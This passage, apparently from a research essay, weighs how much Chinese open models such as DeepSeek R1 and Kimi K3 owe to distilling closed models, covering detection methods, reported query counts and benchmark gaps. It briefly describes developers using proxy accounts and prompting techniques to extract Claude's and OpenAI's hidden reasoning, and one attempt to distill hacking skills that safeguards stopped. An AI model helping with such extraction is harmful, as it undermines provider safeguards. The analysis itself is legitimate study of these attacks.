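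*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure such clues. The first checks for contradictions in a model's answers about its identity, such as naming the wrong developer. The second compares the model's answers with those of other models at several levels of detail. A high similarity score may mean that one model was trained on the other's outputs, but two models can also answer alike because they were trained on the same web pages or because a question has only one sensible answer.

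Most of the well-known models that Lee and colleagues tested, closed and open, showed a high degree of distillation by these measures. The exceptions they name are Claude, Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. DeepSeek is not among them, but because most models scored high, a high score is only weak evidence that a particular developer deliberately collected a rival's outputs.

Lee and colleagues also found stronger signs of distillation in base models than in models that had gone through later training. Deliberate distillation usually happens during supervised fine-tuning, so if that were the main cause, the signs should grow stronger after it. Chatbot text in the pretraining data is a likely explanation for the opposite result. Later training may then hide the signs, since a developer can teach a model its own name with a few examples. A model that gives the right name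 may therefore still have been distilled from another model.

How much a sign should count depends on how often it would appear without deliberate distillation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of distilled models sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and that 60% of other models do too because of web text. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability of distillation only to 60%:

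0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

A sign that almost never reaches the web is much stronger evidence of distillation. If 50% of distilled models showed it and only 1% of others did, the same calculation would put the probability of distillation at 98%. OpenAI's claim about R1's reasoning structures might describe such a sign, because o1's full traces are not public and web crawlers could not have collected many of them.

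The resemblance has other possible causes. DeepSeek writes that it gave R1's reasoning a first-person, conversational style to suit users. R1 often uses "I", while R1-Zero more often uses "we" or avoids the first person. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero suddenly began using "wait" much more during reinforcement learning, as it went back over its earlier steps. Some phrases that seem typical of reasoning models may therefore appear because they help a model solve problems, or because a developer thought they read well.

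A closed developer could run a better test with its own records. It could take answers it gave only to the suspected accounts, preferably ones with unusual mistakes or wording, and check whether the new model was much more likely to reproduce them than similar answers given to other customers. It could also plant harmless peculiarities in its answers to those accounts and later check whether the new model reproduces them. A clear match would be good evidence that the new model's developer trained on those answers. OpenAI hasn't published such a test for R1.

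Even a perfect test for traces of a teacher model would not measure how much the student had gained from it. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models copied ChatGPT's style closely without improving on broad benchmarks, and any good test would have detected them. But when a developer uses a closed model only as a grader, the student never trains on the grader's text, so it may improve a great deal while its own text shows no sign of a teacher.

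### R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained before R1, is the best public evidence of what the company could do without a teacher model. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but did not describe how to reason.

For each question, the model wrote a group of attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward r, mainly for a correct final answer and partly for following the format. GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning procedure, then computed how much better or worse the attempt was than the others:

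A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, A is about +1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. This requires only the right answer to the question, not an example of good reasoning. Even if a closed model had supplied those answers, which DeepSeek does not suggest, they would have contained very little information about how to find them.

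R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The same method, with 64 attempts, raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and built R1 in stages. The table shows how R1-Zero compares with R1 at each of them.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after cold-start SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Finished R1 |
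|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero had nearly all of R1's ability in competition math, and it did better than R1 on the science questions. So even if DeepSeek had secretly used OpenAI's text in the later stages of R1's training, that text could not account for much of the difference between R1 and an ordinary chatbot in these subjects. It could account for more of R1's progress in programming, following instructions and writing answers that people like. The writing and assistant skills on the agencies' list are closer to these abilities than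 to math and science.

The table also shows that V3-Base went from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME with only a few thousand cold-start examples and no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says those examples came from R1-Zero, but traces from another strong reasoning model might have worked about as well. A developer could therefore gain a lot from a collection of teacher text small enough to escape notice. DeepSeek did not need such a collection if it trained R1-Zero the way it describes, because R1-Zero could supply the examples.

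R1-Zero's weights are public, so anyone can confirm what it can do, but no one can tell from the weights how DeepSeek trained it, which makes replications by other groups important. In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Tunstall said the evidence was by then fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone can produce very strong results. Reinforcement learning also made the models that Yue and colleagues tested, some of them from other developers, better at solving problems on the first attempt.

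A successful replication shows that the method works, so DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's traces for this step, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used some. Replications on smaller models also don't confirm R1-Zero's full result, because performance depends heavily on model size. On AIME, DeepSeek's own attempt with a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 31 points lower than R1-Zero.

### What the base model may have absorbed

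R1-Zero started from a base model. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the paper for Nature, points out that reinforcement learning needs a base model that already guesses fairly well. He gives the example of a model that makes 15 guesses at a problem. If all of them are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem.

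V3-Base solves AIME problems 15.6% of the time on average. A model with that chance of solving a problem will get at least one of 15 attempts right 92% of the time. If its chance is only 1%, that falls to 14%. A moderately better base model can therefore learn from many more of its training problems, and text from other models may have helped to make V3-Base better. DeepSeek similarly writes in the supplement that V3-Base saw a large amount of worked reasoning in its math and code data, and that this lets it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

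DeepSeek tried to test this with a base model that could not have seen o1's reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, where Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 4.6%. The 2025 problems did not exist when Alibaba released the model, so it can't have memorized their answers.

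The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason better through reinforcement learning without having been trained on text from o1. But Qwen2-Math-7B may well have been trained on answers from GPT-4 and other chatbots, which were common on the web by 2024. It also scored far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Results from a small model specialized in math can't show how V3-Base would have done without AI-written text. The cleanest test would be to train a large base model only on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then repeat the whole procedure, but that would be expensive.

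However, OpenAI's answers on the web probably did not teach V3-Base most of what R1-Zero could do. The chatbots that wrote most of those answers were poor at competition math. V3-Base started at 15.6% on AIME, above GPT-4o, and then improved by 62 points during training that used no example answers. Web text from weaker models may have given V3-Base a better starting point, perhaps by exposing it to many short worked solutions, but could not have shown it how to solve most of the problems that R1-Zero later solved.

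This accidental text doesn't count as distillation in the method gap in any case, because O(0), the best open score without access to closed models' outputs, doesn't exclude it. If DeepSeek's account is right, DeepSeek could build almost all of R1's ability in math and science itself. DeepSeek did know from o1 that such a model was possible, but O(0) doesn't exclude that kind of knowledge either.

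If the account is wrong and DeepSeek did use OpenAI's outputs in R1's fine-tuning, the gain in those two subjects was probably still small, because R1-Zero had already reached about the same level. The gain in writing and general usefulness could have been larger, but there isn't enough public information to estimate it well.

R1-Zero is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's later models. It shows that by January 2025 DeepSeek could train a strong reasoning model on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's 2026 letter and most of the agencies' list are about text that DeepSeek allegedly collected after that. Some of that text was allegedly for agent work, where a program often can't check the result as easily. A developer that doesn't need a teacher model for math may still need one for agent work.

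## How much distillation adds to leading open models

R1-Zero shows what DeepSeek could do in math and science by early 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI say that by 2026 Chinese developers were collecting outputs from the two companies' models on a far larger scale, largely for coding, reasoning and agent work. Both companies have published query counts, but estimates of how much the outputs helped are based on other evidence and range from almost nothing to most of what these developers have achieved.

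### What Anthropic and OpenAI counted

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it told US lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Risky Biz's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. It reported its highest counts in September (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

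| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | February |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | September |
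| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so its two counts can't be added together.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers used proxy services, which resell access through thousands of accounts. It says it traced the February campaigns mainly through internet addresses and request metadata. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

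These details make it credible that the developers were behind much of the traffic, but outsiders can't check the counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, describes the February and June figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Nobody has independently verified the provider's September figures either. Proxy services also make requests hard to attribute because they mix many customers' traffic. One pool of accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also has an interest in making these claims, since it competes with these developers and cites their campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

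OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The requests sent to OpenAI's models used a prompting technique to extract their hidden reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 of these requests on 24 and 25 July, from more than 4,000 users, and later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July and that the company had stopped it by 28 July. It linked a core part of the activity to people connected with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026).

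None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on the September report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese government has called such accusations groundless.

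### From exchanges to training text

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped develop Olmo 3, converted the February counts into tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion. The multiplication is right, with a little rounding:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion

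That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's SFT data. Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's later training. MiniMax accounts for almost 80% of it.

The weak point is the number of tokens per exchange, which Anthropic hasn't published. A coding agent often works in small steps, such as issuing a command and reading the result, and each step may count as an exchange even if the model writes only a few hundred new tokens. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the total would be about 16 billion, slightly less than Olmo 3's SFT set. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Taken literally, that would mean roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, but the wording is too loose to confirm that figure.

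Many exchanges also never become training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, but says Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its software for developing models. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but ordinary customers' questions are unlikely to be the most useful ones for training a student model.

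But the counts leave out any queries Anthropic failed to detect, and all queries to other companies' models. They may also leave out text that developers bought. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, who got them from services that log their users' conversations.

The volume of distilled data is a poor guide to how much a model benefits, as DeepSeek's February count of 150,000 exchanges shows. Lambert expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. But by his own estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. That is not far below the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, and those models improved enormously. The better reason to expect a small effect is that DeepSeek could already train a strong reasoning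 model. Some of its requests also had purposes that benchmarks hardly measure, such as finding answers that Chinese censors would accept to politically sensitive questions.

DeepSeek's July count is about 80 times as large, so Lambert's February judgment no longer describes the company's use of Claude. But DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, so whatever it collected in July could help only later models.

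The type of data developers collected also matters, since Allouah and colleagues found that student models learn less from summaries than from full reasoning traces. Anthropic says that Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn the coded reference that stands in for its hidden reasoning back into text. If so, some developers have been training on much better material than ordinary API customers receive, and a given number of exchanges could improve a model more than the same number of plain answers.

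Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation significantly improves coding, agent work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, even in subjects the collected text barely covered. It gives no scores and doesn't describe the student models, so its report is evidence that distillation helps, but not of how much. Training on more text doesn't reliably help. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem in itself.

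### Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power saved

In an Epoch AI essay on how developers with little computing power keep up, Anson Ho estimated how much less computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability if it can train on a stronger model's outputs. Ho concluded that the evidence "weakly" suggests a several-fold reduction.

A saving of that size would help a great deal but would not close the gap in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the computing power a developer needs to a third (an invented figure), a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's resources would perform like one with three tenths. Ho doubts that distillation can make up for the whole tenfold difference.

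The first of Ho's three pieces of evidence is the set of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On GPQA Diamond, they did as well as models pretrained with several times as much computing power. On MATH, they matched models pretrained with several orders of magnitude more. Ho finds this difference suspicious, since a general gain in ability should not depend so much on the benchmark. He also writes in a note that the Qwen models learned from R1's full output probabilities, which would make them a poor guide to what a developer can do through an API. He seems to be mistaken about the probabilities, because DeepSeek describes fine-tuning the models on R1's text.

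The results for Olmo 3 cover a broader range of tests. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, pretraining compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 used close to a sixth as much. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the compute needed.

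Even that limit is uncertain. The models that Olmo 3 beat may also have learned from teachers. The comparison would then be between two recipes that both include distillation, and the saving from distillation alone could be larger than sixfold. The count of training tokens also leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher's text. Lambert says the Olmo team used cloud credits and millions of hours of supercomputer time to generate synthetic data.

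Olmo 3 learned to reason partly from the OpenThoughts data, whose reasoning traces came from an open teacher model. This is the more important problem for the method gap, because a developer without access to closed models could still have made that part of the saving.

Ho's last example is OpenAI's mini models, which do nearly as well as its main models in head-to-head votes. The mini models' speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters. But OpenAI has its own training data and the full output probabilities of its teacher models, which outside developers lack. The mini models also do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

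Ho cautions that a much smaller student can't absorb everything its teacher can do, though this matters less for the leading open models, which are very large. Ho adds that distilled models may be unusually well suited to particular benchmarks, which would make the saving look larger than it is in general use, and that closed developers can withhold their best models from the public. Anthropic's September report supports this last point, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

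Lambert explains why distillation is attractive even to a developer that could generate its own text. Export controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can buy, and spending more doesn't easily get around the limit. A closed model's API lets them rent computing power they could not otherwise get, which he thinks is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. On this account, part of what a Chinese developer gains from Claude is more computing power, so a developer with plenty of chips would lose less by running an open teacher model on them instead.

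### The argument from reinforcement learning

Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation is crucial to these developers' progress. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argues in a blog post that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

According to Millidge, training on a teacher's text mainly gets a model to the point where it can solve some problems, and most of the improvement then comes from RLVR. He says that more training on a teacher's text at that later stage would do harm.

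Millidge also thinks developers could get started without a closed teacher by letting a model attempt each problem many times and fine-tuning on the successes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example answers. Microsoft has since deliberately trained a model to reason without other models' traces, though Millidge doubts it removed all of them from its web data. Chinese developers could also pay experts to write solutions, as American developers do on a large scale. He suspects they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and gives much of the same quality.

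He thinks getting started is rarely the hard part. For RLVR, developers have to build a wide variety of tasks, automatic checks that a model can't trick, and software that keeps a large training run stable, all by themselves.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Lambert made a similar argument in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He puts typical SFT data sets at around a million prompts and says that finding good prompts is now often harder than getting good answers. He thinks a closed teacher is most useful when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, on which American models are far ahead. The developer first trains its model on the teacher's solutions, then begins a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to account for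 less of the final result as developers put more into reinforcement learning.

The argument shows convincingly that nobody can build a model like Kimi K3 just by collecting a teacher model's answers. But the teacher's contribution could still be large, because even if a model's score rises mostly during reinforcement learning, that rise may depend on where the model started.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a new kind of task 0.1% of the time, and that SFT on a teacher's solutions raises this to 5%. With 16 attempts per task, the original model succeeds at least once on 1.6% of tasks and learns nothing from the rest. After SFT, it succeeds at least once on 56%, so the same computing power yields about 35 times as many useful tasks at the start of reinforcement learning. A developer without a teacher could first collect its own model's successes, as Millidge suggests, but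 at a 0.1% success rate, a thousand solutions would take about a million attempts.

Teacher text can thus be a small part of the training data and still save a lot of computing power, so Millidge's argument and Ho's estimate can both be right. How much it adds to the best open score depends on how much computing power the alternatives take. In competition math they now take little, because open models solve most of the problems and anyone can use their traces. They may take a great deal in a field where no open model has made much progress.

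Anthropic's September report also weakens the claim that developers must build the hard parts themselves. It says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the software projects that its customers had been working on. The student model must still generate its own attempts, but the closed model can write much of the material used to train it. Tasks and tests that Claude wrote for training are closed-model text, so they count toward distillation's contribution. Code from ordinary programming help doesn't count because it never enters the student's training data, though losing that help would also slow a developer down.

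Lambert has dismissed the use of Claude in reinforcement learning, saying it involves very few samples. That fits the February count for DeepSeek much better than the September counts. He also says that a model such as Fable 5 is too expensive to use for grading a student's attempts throughout a long training run. That seems right, but writing a task once and reusing it for thousands of attempts costs much less.

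Neither writer gives scores for the same model trained with and without a closed teacher. Both know the work firsthand. Millidge says that Zyphra also distills from other models, which may give him a reason to defend the practice.

### Whether distillation is the "critical core"

The American agencies reached the opposite conclusion from Lambert and Millidge. They call distillation the "critical core" of AI development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic had made the milder claim in February that the progress of the developers it accused depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

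The developers with the most exchanges have not tended to have the best models, which suggests that the amount of distillation does not largely determine how good a developer's models are. In February, MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot and nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, but the open-weight models that led Epoch's index between January and May came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. From May to July, Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but the model that drew comparisons with the best American models was Moonshot's Kimi K3.

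This comparison is only weak evidence against the agencies. The counts are incomplete, and the developers differ in computing power and staff. Developers that are further behind may distill more because they need it more. Alibaba also keeps some of its best models closed, so its open releases may understate what it gained from distillation. Still, the pattern shows that something other than the volume of closed-model text separates the leading developers from the rest.

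A narrower version of the agencies' claim has better support. Anthropic describes systems at Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu for extracting Claude's reasoning and preparing it for training. If the descriptions are accurate, these companies regularly used distillation to produce fine-tuning data. That falls well short of showing that distillation is the core of everything they do. They also have to pretrain very large models and run reinforcement learning on them, and Lambert cites their published research as evidence that they are good at reinforcement learning.

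SCSP, which shares the agencies' concern about distillation, acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains. It also says that benchmark data alone can't show how much of a developer's progress came from distillation.

### Kimi K3

The dispute over Kimi K3 is about one teacher model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Fable, as Gordon reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The agencies repeated the allegation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it.

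*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Lambert thinks that, as a teacher, Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 launched.

Moonshot could have begun collecting Fable's outputs almost immediately, as MiniMax did with an earlier Claude model. Moonshot had 23 million exchanges with Claude from May to July, an average of 250,000 a day, and at that rate could have collected about 9 million in 37 days. But it would also have had to filter the text, fine-tune K3 on it, run any further reinforcement learning and test the result. That leaves time for a late round of fine-tuning, and perhaps for improvements in a few areas, but too little for Fable to have shaped most of the training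 of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Anthropic's September report also fits poorly with the agencies' claim. Anthropic writes that only one case in the report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. In that case, Zhipu tried to distill Fable's hacking skills and gave up when safeguards got in the way. Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. The agencies could still be right, since Anthropic presents its cases as a selection and Moonshot might have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller. But Anthropic has the best records of who used Fable, and nothing in its report supports the agencies' claim.

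Opus is a more plausible teacher, because Moonshot had access to Opus models for months before K3's release. K3's answers contain some evidence that it learned from Claude in some form. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a substantial share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert attributes such answers to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning traces. The answers don't show which Claude model was the teacher, and web text could account for some of them.

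Another possible explanation is that a few of the answers that claimed to be from Claude really were. Greenblatt published his analysis before 27 July, when Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights, so the answers presumably came from Moonshot's own servers. Anthropic later said that Moonshot had been forwarding some customers' requests to Claude. Repeating the test on the downloaded weights would rule this explanation out.

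Forwarding could in principle distort benchmark scores too. Anthropic says DeepSeek chose requests to forward by checking whether they came from coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and testers can use the same tools to run agent benchmarks. If DeepSeek forwarded a tester's requests, part of the open model's score would come from Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't claim this happened with any published score, and testers can avoid the problem by running the weights themselves.

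K3's results are consistent with either view of distillation. The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including programming, and trailed only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SCSP gives ECI scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5. If Opus was K3's main teacher, Moonshot must have added something to surpass it, most likely through reinforcement learning. Training on Fable, a stronger teacher, could also explain the results, but anyone who holds this view would have to explain how Fable had such a large effect in so little time.

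OpenAI's accusation has even less bearing on K3. The campaign it describes began 15 days before K3's release and peaked eight days after it. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per request, the 16,000 requests at the peak would total at most 0.4 billion tokens. Text from that peak could have gone into a later model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July, but K3.1 Pro isn't a clean test of how Moonshot does without closed models to distill from, because Moonshot had also been collecting far more text from Claude.

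## Whether private and new tests remove the bias

Outsiders can't retrain Kimi K3 without Claude's text, but they can test it on different questions. The most common proposal for correcting the measured gap is to compare models on questions that are private or newer than the models, so that developers could not have trained towards them. Open models often fall further behind on such questions. Private and new tests are therefore a better guide to how far apart the models are, but scores on them still include any ability that an open model really learned from a closed model.

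### Three reasons for a high public score

An open model can do well on a public coding benchmark for several reasons. The questions and answers may have leaked into its training data, so that it has partly memorized the solutions. Its developer may have trained it on tasks built to resemble the benchmark's, which is called benchmark targeting. Or it may have become better at programming by training on a closed model's solutions.

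Developers can target a benchmark without using a teacher model. Cloutier and colleagues write that developers can easily raise a public score by building reinforcement learning environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks. Developers can also buy such environments. Lambert writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the companies following them, often Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. He thinks people who treat distillation as the main cause of Chinese progress overlook this market. He believes Chinese developers can currently keep up on any test that an environment can imitate.

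Targeting and distillation can also go together, as when Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 quiz questions modeled on a benchmark's. But a developer can buy environments without querying a closed model, or fine-tune on Claude's answers to everyday coding requests with no benchmark in mind.

The table shows what should happen to an open model's advantage on other tests, depending on where it came from.

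| Source of the advantage | Private test | New test in a familiar field | Test in an unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Benchmark targeting | Mostly disappears, unless developers know the format | Shrinks | Mostly disappears |
| Ability learned from a teacher | Remains | Remains | Remains only if the ability is general |

Benchmark targeting and distillation are hardest to tell apart in fields unfamiliar to the model. DeepSeek's distilled 7B student was strong at competition math and nearly useless at agent work. We would expect a similar pattern if its developer had targeted math benchmarks. Closed developers can target benchmarks too, so a private test widens the measured gap only if open models' scores drop more than closed models' scores.

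### Private benchmarks against public ones

Epoch AI suggests that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks because their developers "more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks", meaning they work harder to raise those scores. Epoch added this point to its May estimate, Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), after publication. The original version didn't mention private benchmarks.

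The most detailed evidence comes from WeirdML, a private benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. In 2025 the researchers who run it measured how long open models took to reach each level of accuracy that a closed model had reached. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama 3.1-405B. On Epoch's index, the same Llama model scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is newer and stronger than GPT-4. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, no open model had matched o1 on WeirdML, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had all tried. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because they had very little data.

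In 2026 the WeirdML team extended the method to 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the release of the first closed model to cross each threshold and the release of the first open model to do so. For example, if OpenAI's o1-preview (released 12 September 2024) was the first closed model past a threshold and DeepSeek's R1 (released 20 January 2025) was the first open one, the gap is 4.3 months. If the same pair came first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted the gap once.

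From about 110 such gaps, they estimated that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around R1's release and then grew. A gap enters the data only when an open model closes it, so the estimate measures how old closed models were when open ones matched them, not how long the current closed leaders will stay ahead.

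The team concluded that open developers probably leave some benchmark questions in their training data, train towards the tests, or both. But the two groups of benchmarks also differ in subject. The public group is mostly exams, school and competition math, and coding, while the private group includes visual puzzles, trick questions and WeirdML's unusual tasks. When the team sorted the benchmarks by subject, reasoning had the largest gap, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the team couldn't separate the effect of privacy from that of subject. An open model trained on no leaked questions could still do worse on the private group because its training was mostly math and code. Comparing published and unpublished questions from the same benchmark would be a cleaner test.

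Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI means sending the questions to their developers' servers. If closed developers benefited, the gap measured on private benchmarks overstates the real one. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores without anyone noticing. These problems could account for part of the difference between the two estimates, though nobody has measured how much.

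The result also depends on which unusual tests are chosen. Lambert says that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but do unexpectedly well on countless other tests. He thinks that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but that it would be wrong to attribute their results to overfitting alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, is more suspicious of Kimi K3. He finds the model brittle, which suggests to him that Moonshot tuned it towards benchmarks at the expense of generalization. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, and a hunch about brittleness is much weaker evidence than a held-out test.

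### Government tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, two of which it describes as held-out and uncontaminated. These two were the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is close to the WeirdML team's estimate for private benchmarks, but most of CAISI's benchmarks were not held out, and V4-Pro did badly on at least one of those too. On that benchmark, a hacking test called CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI reports that V4-Pro scored 32%, Claude Opus 4.6 46% and GPT-5.5 71%. On ARC-AGI-2, which was held out, V4-Pro scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. The gaps are similar in size, so keeping questions secret can't be the only cause of the eight-month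 lag.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller lag when it tested V4-Pro, along with GLM-5.2, on its own cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute reports that V4-Pro did about as well on the 70 separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

Like GLM-5.2, V4-Pro fell further behind in simulated network attacks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. V4-Pro did not get as far in it as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber work even when new. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

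AISI developed both tests, so the difference between them probably has more to do with task length than with secrecy. AISI also found that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The WeirdML team found that the gap on private benchmarks was growing. Both findings can be right, since they cover different skills, but together they make a single correction for private tests hard to defend.

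### New tests

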